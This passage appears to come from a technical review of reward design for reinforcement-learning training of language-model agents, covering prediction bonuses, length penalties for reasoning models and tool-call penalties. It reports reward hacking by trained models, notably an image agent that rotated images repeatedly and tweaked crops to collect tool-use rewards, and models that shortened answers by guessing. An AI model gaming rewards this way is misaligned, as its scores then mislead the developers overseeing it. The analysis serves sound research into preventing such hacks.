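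Klassen (2016) goes through the proof in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The extra reward lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of those actions doesn't change.

Klassen also gives a numerical example of the kind of circling seen in the boat race. A bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. To help it learn, the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can gain points forever by going back and forth. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step away from the goal, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus. Researchers in the 1990s left out that subtraction when they trained a simulated bicycle, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

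Wang's bonus is negative when q falls and positive when q rises, so it avoids this mistake. But the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, and q depends on the agent. Two agents in the same kitchen can have different values of q because one predicts better, and an agent's q changes as it trains. As Wang points out, the guarantee therefore does not apply.

Without discounting, the theorem also requires the potential to be zero once an attempt has ended, and Wang's bonus doesn't meet this condition either. If it had met both conditions, the bonus would have totalled −λΦ(start) for every attempt. Attempts in a group start from the same state, so if the software had compared totals, subtracting the mean would have removed the bonus entirely. Because the software pooled steps instead, even a proper potential would have produced differences for the division to enlarge. The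 theorem covers which policy is best in the long run, but not how a particular algorithm behaves during training.

### Testing the explanation

If the division cancels λ, changing λ should have no effect on the advantages. Wang trained the 4B model with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and success at the end of training was 1, 0 and 1 percent.

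This alone doesn't show that the bonus caused the collapse. The penalty for invalid actions also varies within all-fail groups, and if it accounted for most of the variation, the advantages would be insensitive to λ because the bonus contributed little to them. Wang did not record how much each contributed. However, the runs without a bonus had the same penalty and never collapsed. Perhaps the penalty accounts for most of the variation at first, and the bonus does once the agent has learned to avoid invalid actions.

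Removing the division gives stronger evidence. When training kept the bonus but only subtracted the mean, the 4B model finished with a success rate of 52.9 percent on the 140 games, compared with 0.7 percent with the division. A model trained without the division or the bonus reached 57.9 percent. The bonus was harmless in this form, but it didn't help either, and a prediction reward didn't measurably beat training without one in any of Wang's ALFWorld or WebShop runs.

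Other training algorithms fit the same pattern. PPO, which has no groups, did not collapse with the bonus. Neither did RLOO, which compares attempts in a group but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and neither did REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps and still divides within groups, did collapse. Leaving all-fail groups out of training also prevented the collapse, though success ended at 40.7 percent, slightly below the 42.9 percent of ordinary training.

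A further test replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied by the same amount. The agent succeeded only 23 percent of the time in the last checks of training, but its success rate never fell to zero for good. Amplified noise hinders learning, but the agent can't learn to collect it. The lasting collapse seems to happen only when the agent can control the bonus.

In WebShop, adding the bonus reduced success from 60 percent to 0.5 percent in a small version of the shop and from 28.5 percent to 0.5 percent in the full version. Removing the division in the small shop restored success to 57.5 percent. Because WebShop gives partial credit, there were no groups in which every attempt got exactly the same reward. The condition for failure must therefore be broader, namely that the bonus accounts for most of the variation within the group, whether or not every attempt fails. Wang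 argues that this was the case in WebShop but did not measure it, so the explanation is less well supported there than in ALFWorld.

Most of these tests are single runs, and many of the results come from checks on 32 games, where chance alone can shift a success rate by nearly nine points, so small differences mean little. The collapses are much larger, and they occurred in all eleven ALFWorld and WebShop runs that kept the bonus and the ordinary division within groups. It's less clear how far the result extends, because one person ran the study, with one family of small models, one kind of prediction and a quarter of the usual amount of training. A stronger model would produce fewer all-fail groups on these tasks, but developers usually train stronger models on harder tasks. The cancelling follows from the formula, so it does not depend on the experiments.

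### Training on the predictions directly

Wang also tried using the predictions without putting them in the reward. The correct prediction is known after each step, so the training software can make the model more likely to write it. This is an auxiliary loss, a second training objective alongside the reward. It does not pass through the group normalisation, so its weight still controls how strongly it affects training.

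With the 4B model, this appeared to work very well. Wang then replaced the correct predictions with placebos: the same predictions shuffled between steps, random words in the format of a prediction, and random words without the format. The table gives success rates on the 140 games. Each column is a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run. A dash means Wang had no result on these games.

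| Auxiliary training text | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Correct predictions | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Shuffled predictions | 81.4% | 67.9% | – |
| Random words in the format | 87.1% | – | – |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% | – | – |

The placebos did about as well as the correct predictions or better, so the agent's gain did not come from knowing its surroundings. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either, since going over the ordinary training data twice gave 48.6 percent. Randomly disturbing the updates produced no gain. Wang concludes that training on the additional text acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from settling too early into narrow habits. The controls support this mainly by ruling out alternatives, and they don't show how the effect comes about.

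This method is not reliably safe either. With the 8B model, training on correct predictions at full weight ended at zero success for two of three seeds and at 85 percent for the third. Training on shuffled predictions reached 79.3 percent with the one seed tried. In the small WebShop, two seeds ended at 63 and 46 percent, against 60 percent for ordinary training. The division can't have amplified the auxiliary loss, so it doesn't explain the two failures at 8B, and Wang has no other explanation for them.

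### A bonus that helps when every attempt fails

Wang's subtitle, "the channel, not the content, decides what works", fits the placebo results but is too strong as a claim about rewards. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) deliberately train on a normalised bonus in all-fail groups, also in ALFWorld and WebShop, and report that it helps (*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*).

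Their bonus is the share of steps that bring the agent to an observation it has not yet had in that attempt. An agent that stays in one place and repeats itself scores close to zero. The bonus applies only when every attempt in a group has earned nothing. The algorithm normalises the bonus within the group before multiplying it by a weight of 0.3, so normalisation doesn't cancel the weight.

With a 1.5B model and GiGPO, the bonus raised average success from 86.7 to 92.2 percent in ALFWorld and from 65.0 to 72.4 percent in WebShop. With plain GRPO, the gain in ALFWorld was under two points, which is within the variation between runs. The content of the bonus mattered, since success in ALFWorld fell to 78.1 percent when Yang, Cai and colleagues shuffled the scores among the attempts and to 83.6 percent when they used random scores, both worse than with no bonus.

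Applying the bonus to every group did less well on average. Under plain GRPO, it reduced ALFWorld success from 72.8 percent without any bonus to 68.3 percent. A short, efficient success can visit fewer new places than a long, aimless failure, in which case the bonus favours the failure and opposes the success term. Now that the division no longer cancelled the weight, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced success from 92.2 to 78.3 percent.

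A high score does not mean that a failed attempt was close to succeeding. The researchers let 246 pairs of failed attempts continue for 25 more steps. The higher-scoring attempts succeeded 4.5 percent of the time and the others 3.3 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The benefit seems to come from getting a stuck agent to try actions that change something. As the agent began to succeed, the share of comparisons that used the bonus fell from 29.4 percent early in training to 4.7 percent at the end.

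## Reasoning models paid for short answers

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer, often at much greater length than the problem needs. Developers pay for the extra tokens and users wait for them, so many developers add a reward for short answers. Some models trained with this reward have learned to answer in half the tokens with the same accuracy, while others guess instead of working through the problem.

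### Why correct answers get long

A reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize length, but that doesn't explain why answers grow. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at problems that a model already solved on every attempt before training. These problems give GRPO no direct signal, yet the answers to them got longer as training went on. The model also used more words such as "wait" and "however", which often start a new stretch of reasoning. These words increased most on hard problems, where rechecking can correct a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns the habit on hard problems and carries it over to easy ones because it uses the same parameters for both.

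GRPO may contribute to the length of wrong answers because its standard form averages over the tokens of each answer, which discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. *R²PO* (2026) reports that, in a small check on 100 grade-school problems, 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212.

Training doesn't always lengthen answers, though. In *Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), plain GRPO shortened the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 9,250 tokens to 5,998 and raised its average accuracy from 68.9 to 70.6 percent. Training usually cuts attempts off at a maximum length, and an answer that stops before its conclusion counts as wrong. A correctness reward can therefore favour brevity in a model that starts out verbose, which is probably what happened here. In *Reinforcement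 Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank a model's answers to almost nothing without any length term. A fair test of a length term therefore compares models trained the same way with and without it, rather than comparing the trained model with the untrained one.

### Four ways to charge for length

ℓ is the number of tokens in an answer, and L is the maximum allowed. A flat penalty reduces the reward for every answer in proportion to its length. A correct-only bonus rewards brevity only when the answer is right. A fixed threshold ignores length up to a limit. The table shows the reward each would give, using illustrative numbers, with L = 8,000 and a threshold of 4,000 tokens.

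| Reward | Correct, 2,000 tokens | Correct, 6,000 tokens | Wrong, 500 tokens | Wrong, 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty: S − 0.3ℓ/L | 0.925 | 0.775 | −0.019 | −0.225 |
| Correct-only bonus: S + 0.3S(1 − ℓ/L) | 1.225 | 1.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold: S up to 4,000 tokens, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A step-level penalty, the remaining form, divides an answer into stretches of reasoning and charges most for those that contribute least.

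With the flat penalty, a model can earn more reward by giving shorter answers, even if more of them are wrong. In a test from *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, its answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. By those figures, the average reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, so the training worked as designed, but the penalty per token was too high.

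A high weight explains some other collapses less convincingly. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports that a flat penalty of at most 1 drove accuracy to zero whether a correct answer earned 2 or 5. With a reward of 5, even an attempt that uses every available token is worth making if its chance of success is above 20 percent.

Some designers instead reward a model for coming close to an exact target length. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that predicts what shoppers will search for, warns that a model rewarded this way can repeat itself to reach the target. It adds that a short answer may be concise or may be a popular guess made without reading the input, and that the two can't be distinguished by length alone.

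### Eleven reward designs compared

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (June 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues investigated why length terms so often cause collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B under 11 reward designs and kept everything else the same, including the roughly 15,000 mathematics problems, the groups of 16 attempts and the 1,200 training steps. Their main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model solved 88.8 percent of them using an average of 5,553 tokens.

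In the central comparison, every run used the correct-only bonus from the table above. The runs differed in the weight w on a second length term, which applied to wrong answers. Two runs with different random seeds set w to zero, and one run used each of the other weights. The cells give accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500.

| Step | w = 0, run A | w = 0, run B | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.10 |
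|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a length term on wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable, and that removing the term is necessary but not sufficient to prevent it. Across the study, all eight runs with a continuous term of this kind collapsed, compared with one of the six runs that used other designs.

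### What caused the collapse?

The table supports this conclusion less well than the tally does. Run B had no length term on wrong answers, yet it followed almost the same course as the run with w at 0.01. The two controls gave different results and each weight had only one run, so it's hard to say that the term made any difference. Run A also deteriorated, losing more than three points of accuracy in the last 200 steps. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, it finished at 33.2 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for the untrained model.

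The tally also depends on how one sorts the designs. GRPO-LEAD, an earlier method, gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length, and it also collapsed, to 55.8 percent. Lee and colleagues must have counted it among the eight, because they name run B as the only collapse in the other category. Three runs in their published tables combine a fixed, continuous bonus for short correct answers with no length term on wrong ones, and two of those three collapsed.

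The printed formula and the analysis also disagree about which wrong answers the length term favours. The formula subtracts w(1 − ℓ/L) from the reward for a wrong answer. With w at 0.1 and the study's limit of 8,192 tokens, a wrong answer of 500 tokens loses 0.094 and one of 6,000 loses 0.027, so the formula favours long wrong answers. The analysis assumes a penalty of wℓ, which favours short ones. *Logics-STEM* (2026) deliberately rewards longer wrong answers more, on the grounds that a longer attempt often leads the model to correct itself. If Lee and colleagues trained with the formula they printed, their theory explains a pressure that did not exist. They may have done so, since the table shows longer answers at steps 400 and 600 where w is larger. If their code has the opposite sign, the analysis could still be right. The paper links to no code, and no corrected version seems to be public.

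The study includes one ordinary flat penalty, S − 0.3ℓ/L, which lowers the reward for long wrong answers. That run ended at 68.0 percent and 561 tokens, so the analysis may well apply to it.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the advantages stay bounded as the answers approach the same length. Lee and colleagues also argue that the advantages grow without limit, but this contradicts their own equation. In a group of two wrong answers with different lengths, the advantages are +1 and −1 however close the lengths are, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed about 3.9. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in length count as much as large ones. The weight w cancels here, as it did for Yu Wang's prediction bonus, so in these groups a w of 0.01 has nearly the same effect as 0.1.

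But groups in which all 16 attempts fail must have been fairly rare. If the model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, this happens in 2.8 percent of groups. If it solves a problem 95 percent of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in 44 percent of groups. A model that starts near 89 percent on MATH-500 probably met far more all-correct groups. In those groups, only the bonus for short correct answers varies, and its weight cancels as well. All five runs in the table had that bonus, which makes it a simpler possible explanation than the term on wrong answers.

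The success term should counter this pressure once short reasoning causes failures, but evidently it was too weak. A finding by Wang, Deng and colleagues suggests why. They tracked the correlation between length and correctness within each group under two kinds of length penalty. At the start of training, the correlation was negative, meaning that shorter answers were more likely to be right, so the success and length terms both favoured brevity. The correlation rose toward zero as training continued. GRPO compares only the attempts a model makes, so perhaps by the time the model needs longer reasoning, its groups contain too few long attempts to show that longer reasoning would succeed.

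The designs with a fixed threshold did not collapse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the slope of the reward, which is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient can act on length. That can't be the whole reason, because GRPO uses differences between rewards, not the slope. A group with answers on both sides of the threshold still gets full-size advantages. A threshold is safer because the pressure stops once every answer is under the limit. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a softened version in which the penalty begins only in a buffer zone just below the maximum length. For correct answers, the penalty is also weaker on problems that the model seldom solves.

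### ACOER's moving budget

Lee and colleagues' own remedy is ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward). A wrong answer earns nothing for its length. A correct answer earns

1 + α · log(1 + 5(1 − ℓ/B)) / log 6

B is a token budget, set at 85 percent of the running average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512. It shrinks as the answers get shorter, so the same proportional saving keeps earning about the same bonus. The weight α starts at 0.02 and stays between 0.01 and 0.5. At each update it grows by 2 percent, or shrinks by 5 percent if accuracy has dropped by two points or more over 100 steps.

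The printed formula must be incomplete, because its logarithm is undefined once an answer reaches 1.2 times the budget. The budget is 85 percent of the average length, so this happens at 1.02 times the average, and many correct answers must be longer than that. The code presumably sets some minimum. If it gives no bonus to answers over budget, ACOER behaves somewhat like a threshold that tightens as the model improves.

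The results are good. The first column of figures is for the untrained model.

| Benchmark | Before | After ACOER |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% / 5,553 tokens | 88.4% / 2,134 tokens |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% / 7,958 tokens | 78.1% / 3,509 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% / 13,298 tokens | 36.7% / 8,922 tokens |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% / 9,579 tokens | 55.3% / 5,177 tokens |

AIME 2025 is a high-school competition with only 30 problems, so the gain there is two more correct answers. On MATH-500, ACOER cut responses to the easiest problems from 2,814 tokens to 603 and responses to the hardest from 8,404 to 3,986. Accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent.

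All of this comes from a single run, and the plain correct-only bonus also avoided collapse in one of its two runs, so this is weak evidence that ACOER is safer. If it is safer, the reason is unclear. In an all-correct group α cancels, so lowering it when accuracy drops does not reduce the pressure there. If α updates at every step, as the notation suggests, a run without setbacks would also raise it from 0.02 to its ceiling of 0.5 in about 163 updates, well above the 0.3 used in the run that collapsed. The moving budget may matter more, but no published table separates its effect from that of the changing α.

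### Keeping length apart from correctness

Other researchers change how the length term enters the advantage. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, start from a problem with penalizing length only in correct answers. When a group also contains wrong answers, the penalty shrinks the advantage of the correct ones. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, the correct ones average 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. A correct answer of average length earns 0.6, and the group's mean is 0.15 because wrong answers earn zero. The correct answer is then 0.45 above the mean, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. A correct answer longer than 8,500 tokens falls below the mean, so training discourages it.

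The difference in reward between two correct answers doesn't depend on the wrong ones, so the damage is to the credit for being correct. GRPO's division largely restores that credit, but it also magnifies the reward differences due to length.

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, had also noticed that a correct answer can get a negative advantage, and that a wrong answer can get a positive one. They gave a reward of −1 to answers that ran past the maximum length, which could leave a wrong answer within the limit above its group's average. They clip the advantages to prevent both problems.

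Peng and colleagues instead calculate one advantage for correctness and another for length, and subtract the second from the first. The length advantage compares a correct answer only with the other correct answers in its group. They then multiply it by the share of the group that is correct, so length counts a quarter as much when 4 of 16 attempts succeed as when all of them do. They apply this weight after normalising the lengths, so the normalisation doesn't cancel it.

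The test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. With an ordinary linear penalty, the model averaged 64.6 percent accuracy with 4,747 tokens. With the decoupled method, it averaged 68.5 percent with 4,908 tokens, almost four points higher at nearly the same length.

The ordinary penalty reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421 and accuracy fell from 81.2 to 76.1 percent. On AIME 2025, the model trained with the penalty still did better than the untrained model, though it gained less than one trained without any length term. Peng and colleagues blame the penalty mainly for cutting reasoning on hard problems, but their results suggest putting more emphasis on easy ones. That pattern fits the pressure to shorten answers in all-correct groups, which are most common on easy problems.

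### Charging for the steps that do least

Even when a length penalty on the whole answer works as intended, it discourages useful and useless parts alike. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two by dividing the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens. After each chunk, they compute the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and a chunk that raises this probability counts as useful. A correct answer that is 50 percent longer than the median correct answer in its group gets a total penalty of 0.5, which falls mostly on the chunks that raised the probability least. Wrong answers and those shorter than the median get no penalty. The method needs the correct answer in advance, so it can't be used to train a model on problems without an answer key.

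Li and colleagues tested the score by deleting chunks from the reasoning and letting the model continue. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points when they deleted a high-scoring chunk, 5.5 when they deleted a random one and 1.3 when they deleted a low-scoring one. The score therefore identifies reasoning that affects accuracy, at least on average.

Further runs on the 1.5B model show what each part contributes, averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code.

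| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Correctness, penalty on the whole answer | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Correctness and useful steps, no penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| The same, penalty spread evenly over steps | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| The same, penalty aimed at the least useful steps | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from adding useful steps to the reward, before any length penalty is applied. Targeting the penalty rather than spreading it evenly then uses a fifth fewer tokens at the same accuracy. When Li and colleagues raised the weight on the step-level advantage much beyond 0.4, accuracy dropped, especially on the hardest problems.

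Li's and Peng's teams used the same 1.5B model, so their results are roughly comparable, although their training data and token limits differed. On MATH-500, the step-level method cut tokens by 67 percent and the decoupled method by 30 percent, and both ended above 86 percent accuracy. On AIME 2025, the step-level method cut tokens by 62 percent and left accuracy at 23.3 percent. The decoupled method cut them by only 21 percent, but accuracy rose from 21.9 to 26.5 percent. The step-level method clearly saves more tokens, but the decoupled method is simpler and perhaps the better choice where the hardest problems matter most.

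### When shorter answers are also better

Developers often report that a length term made a model more accurate, but much of that gain usually comes from the reinforcement learning itself. The next table compares several methods against training on correctness alone. Each row averages over the benchmarks that the method's researchers chose, except the ACOER row, which covers only MATH-500.

| Method | Correctness only | With a preference for short answers |
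|---|---|---|
| ACOER, 1.7B model | 88.8% / 4,091 tokens | 88.4% / 2,134 tokens |
| Peng and colleagues, 1.5B | 68.1% / 6,061 tokens | 68.5% / 4,908 tokens |
| Tan and colleagues, 7B | 71.3% / 7,263 tokens | 71.1% / 4,656 tokens |
| Li and colleagues, 14B | 77.4% / 6,975 tokens | 77.6% / 4,324 tokens |
| Wang, Deng and colleagues, 8B | 70.6% / 5,998 tokens | 71.7% / 5,133 tokens |

These methods shorten answers with little change in accuracy. The largest gain, in the last row, comes from a method with no length penalty in the reward. Wang, Deng and colleagues give extra reinforcement to the shortest correct answer in each group, so training favors brevity only when the answer is correct. Ordinary length penalties on the same model reduced accuracy to 67.6 and 64.4 percent.

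Wu and colleagues report a larger improvement from an even milder intervention. When every answer in a group is correct, they truncate any that is more than three standard deviations longer than the mean and score it again, so an answer that loses its conclusion counts as wrong. This affects roughly one answer in 200, and none on problems the model sometimes fails. On AIME 2024, a 7B model trained this way scored 62.6 percent using 4,903 tokens, compared with 57.6 percent and 9,983 tokens for a baseline rewarded only for correctness. The recipe also includes measures to keep the model exploring, so truncation may not account for all of the improvement. The limit on answer length during training also matters. A 32B model improved slightly on its original 72.4 percent with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but fell to 65.3 percent with a limit of 4,000.

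*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) suggests that brevity might help because a long answer spreads the learning signal over many tokens that contribute little, while a short one concentrates it on the steps that decide the result. This is plausible, but a higher score alone doesn't establish it.

A length penalty can also limit the side effects of another reward. The audio model whose answers shrank to nothing under plain GRPO did better with an added reward for the quality of its reasoning steps, graded against a rubric. Its answers grew without limit when this reward was used without a length penalty, but their length stayed stable throughout training when both were used. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* links this stability to higher accuracy.

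## Tool-using agents charged for each call

Searching the web or running code takes time and often costs money, so designers may penalize an agent for tool calls as well as for tokens. Unlike a length penalty, a penalty on tool calls can lead the agent to stop calling tools altogether, and its training then contains no attempts that show what the tools are good for.

### An image model that stopped using its tools

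ScienceOne AI, a developer of models for scientific work, describes such a case in *S1-VL* (2026). Its model answers questions about images and can write Python code to crop, enlarge or mark them, up to eight times per question. The reward in the last stage of training was originally

R = 0.5A + 0.3K + 0.2T

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. K is a consistency score that averages two checks: whether the reasoning supports the answer, and whether the last crop shows enough to answer the question. T is the efficiency term, which gave the maximum score for zero or one call and less for each further call, and the model learned never to call a tool.

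T gave full marks for both zero calls and one, so the preference for zero seems to have come from the consistency score. An attempt without a crop skipped the crop check, while an attempt with a poor crop could lose 0.15. A correct answer is worth 0.5, so if half the model's crops are poor, a call has to raise the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points to offset the expected penalty. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, put the usual gain from image tools such as cropping at only 2 to 5 percent, so avoiding tools was the better choice for a model that was still bad at cropping.

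The revised reward is

R = 0.5A + 0.3K + 0.1T + 0.1B

B is a bonus of 1 for making at least one call. T is now 0 for no calls and 1 for a single call, then falls along a cosine curve to 0 at eight calls. A badly formatted attempt gets −1 whatever else it does. The table shows the reward for a correct answer with sound reasoning, assuming the reasoning check alone sets K when there is no crop.

| Attempt | Old reward | New reward |
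|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

After the change, the model no longer settled on answering without tools, and its reward curves were steadier. With the new reward, the final training stage raised the score on HRBench-4K, a test of detail in high-resolution images, from 86.4 to 91.4. ScienceOne AI changed T and added B at the same time, but by the formulas the new T alone would have been enough. At T's old weight of 0.2, the new T gives the first call an advantage of 0.2 over no call, the same as T and B give together. Splitting that weight between T and B mainly halves the charge for further calls.

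The new reward also gives a useless crop 0.05 more than no crop, even on a question that the model could have answered at a glance. ScienceOne AI wants the model to use tools only when they help, and its earlier training included examples solved without them, but this reward encourages unnecessary calls. According to the text, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero, but the printed formula doesn't include this rule and would give a wrong answer up to 0.5.

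### Paying for required steps

An agent can also learn to make too many calls, even when no term rewards calls directly. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) train agents on 20 practice services, such as a bank and a calendar, with 343 tools in total. Part of the reward is coverage, the share of steps in a reference solution that the agent completes in a workable order. Coverage alone encourages extra calls, because each one might match a missing step and none can reduce the score.

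Their remedy is a charge that starts only above a budget. If the reference solution has g calls and the agent makes n, the budget and the efficiency term are

B = g + ⌈0.5g⌉

E = −0.5 × max(0, n − B) / B

The brackets mean rounding up. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so the agent can make two extra calls to look something up or recover from a mistake. An agent that makes 12 calls gets E = −0.5, which lowers its reward by 0.075 at a weight of 0.15.

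The efficiency penalty is mild. On the four-call task, the seventh call lowers the reward by 0.0125, while matching one more of the four steps raises it by 0.125 through the coverage term. Considering only these two terms, a speculative call raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10 percent chance of matching a missing step. But the reward also includes a term for the share of calls that use a tool from the reference solution. If the first six calls all use such tools and the seventh doesn't, this term falls by 0.029, more than twice the efficiency penalty. The term therefore penalizes irrelevant calls too, but it doesn't discourage repeated calls to the right tools.

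The researchers retrained a 4-billion-parameter model under several versions of the reward. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and T-Eval scores separate skills such as planning. The flat budget allows exactly as many calls as the reference solution uses.

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
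| No efficiency term | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Adaptive budget | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

On two of the three tests, the flat budget did worse than having no efficiency term. Abdelaziz and colleagues say this is because a flat budget penalises legitimate exploration on complex tasks. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the drop from the adaptive budget to the flat one is almost the same size as a difference they describe as within noise. That difference appeared when they kept the full reward and changed only the model that wrote the practice conversations, and the BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6.

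### Rotating images that are already upright

Guo and colleagues trained a model that also writes code to manipulate images. They rotated or flipped many of the training images, or chose questions about tiny pieces of text, so they knew which tools each question required. The model earns up to 1 point for using the required tools correctly, even if its final answer is wrong. A correct answer also earns 1 point. The points for a crop depend on how well it overlaps the target region, and a later crop earns more only if it improves on the best one so far.

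The agent exploited this in several ways. It kept adjusting a crop for tiny gains in overlap when it already had the answer. It tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn to guarantee the reward for the right one. In one example, it corrected a sideways image with its first call but kept rotating and flipping it, and failed the task because the image was no longer upright.

Guo and colleagues added three penalties of 0.5 each. The first applies when the agent uses more than one turn beyond the number of required tools, and the second when it changes the orientation of an image that needs no tools. The third applies to a correct answer based on a crop that almost entirely misses the target, which suggests that the agent guessed.

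On V\*, a test of finding small details, a 7B model scored 83.7 with the full reward and 71.2 without the penalties, no better than its 71.7 before reinforcement learning. Without the rewards for tool use, it scored 78.5. On a test that requires several tools in sequence, it scored 60.1 with the full reward, 55.9 without the penalties and 50.7 without the tool rewards. Rewarding tool use without penalties, which left the agent able to exploit the rewards, therefore led to a higher score on the multi-tool test than not rewarding it at all, but a lower score on V\*.

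### Multiplying instead of adding

Each of these penalties targets a hack that the researchers had already seen. Gating is more general, because it counts a secondary term only when the agent succeeds. Multiplying the terms is a simple way to do this, since a success score of zero then makes the whole reward zero. *SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for agents that research questions on the web.

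1. A wrong answer earns 0.
2. Among the correct attempts in the group, the algorithm finds the smallest number of calls, C<sub>min</sub>.
3. For a correct attempt with C calls, it computes the relative excess, δ = (C − C<sub>min</sub>) / C<sub>min</sub>.
4. It converts the excess into a multiplier, 2 / (1 + e<sup>δ</sup>), which is 1 for the attempt with the fewest calls and approaches 0 as the excess grows.
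5. It computes a similar multiplier for tokens, and the reward is the product of the two.

The table applies this to an invented group of four attempts, in which the correct ones are equally long.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5 calls | 1.00 | +1.49 |
| Correct, 10 calls | 0.54 | +0.33 |
| Correct, 20 calls | 0.09 | −0.79 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.03 |

A wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one. But the correct answer with 20 calls earns less than the group's average, so training discourages it almost as strongly as the wrong one. Length penalties can have the same effect.

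Xie and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on a 30-billion-parameter model. The cells give accuracy and the average number of tool calls on four sets of difficult research questions.

| Training | GAIA | BrowseComp | XBench | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.5% / 24.5 | 30.9% / 65.5 | 74.0% / 13.4 | 25.9% / 27.9 |
| No efficiency multipliers | 64.1% / 25.4 | 33.9% / 74.1 | 78.0% / 15.5 | 28.3% / 31.1 |
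| No correctness gate | 13.6% / 0.07 | 0.7% / 0.2 | 44.0% / 1.4 | 12.4% / 1.2 |
| Full reward | 69.9% / 20.1 | 32.8% / 47.2 | 77.0% / 10.9 | 27.8% / 19.5 |

Without the gate, the agent almost stopped searching and answered from memory. With the gate, the efficiency multipliers cut calls by 21 to 37 percent. On three of the tests, accuracy was about a point lower than without the multipliers, but on GAIA it was nearly six points higher. On another model, the full method cut calls on GAIA from 20.6 to 10.6 and raised accuracy from 68.2 to 70.9 percent. Instructing that model to avoid unnecessary calls saved only two calls and lowered accuracy to 66.3 percent.

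The printed formula has a weakness when C<sub>min</sub> is zero. Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant, about 0.00000001, to the divisor in step 3 to avoid dividing by zero. If one attempt guesses the answer correctly without any calls, a correct attempt with a single call has an excess of about 100 million and a multiplier of practically zero. Every correct answer in the group that used calls would then earn practically no more reward than a wrong one. The trained agent still made 20 calls per question on GAIA, so either this seldom happened in training or the code prevents it.

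### Multiplying the parts of success

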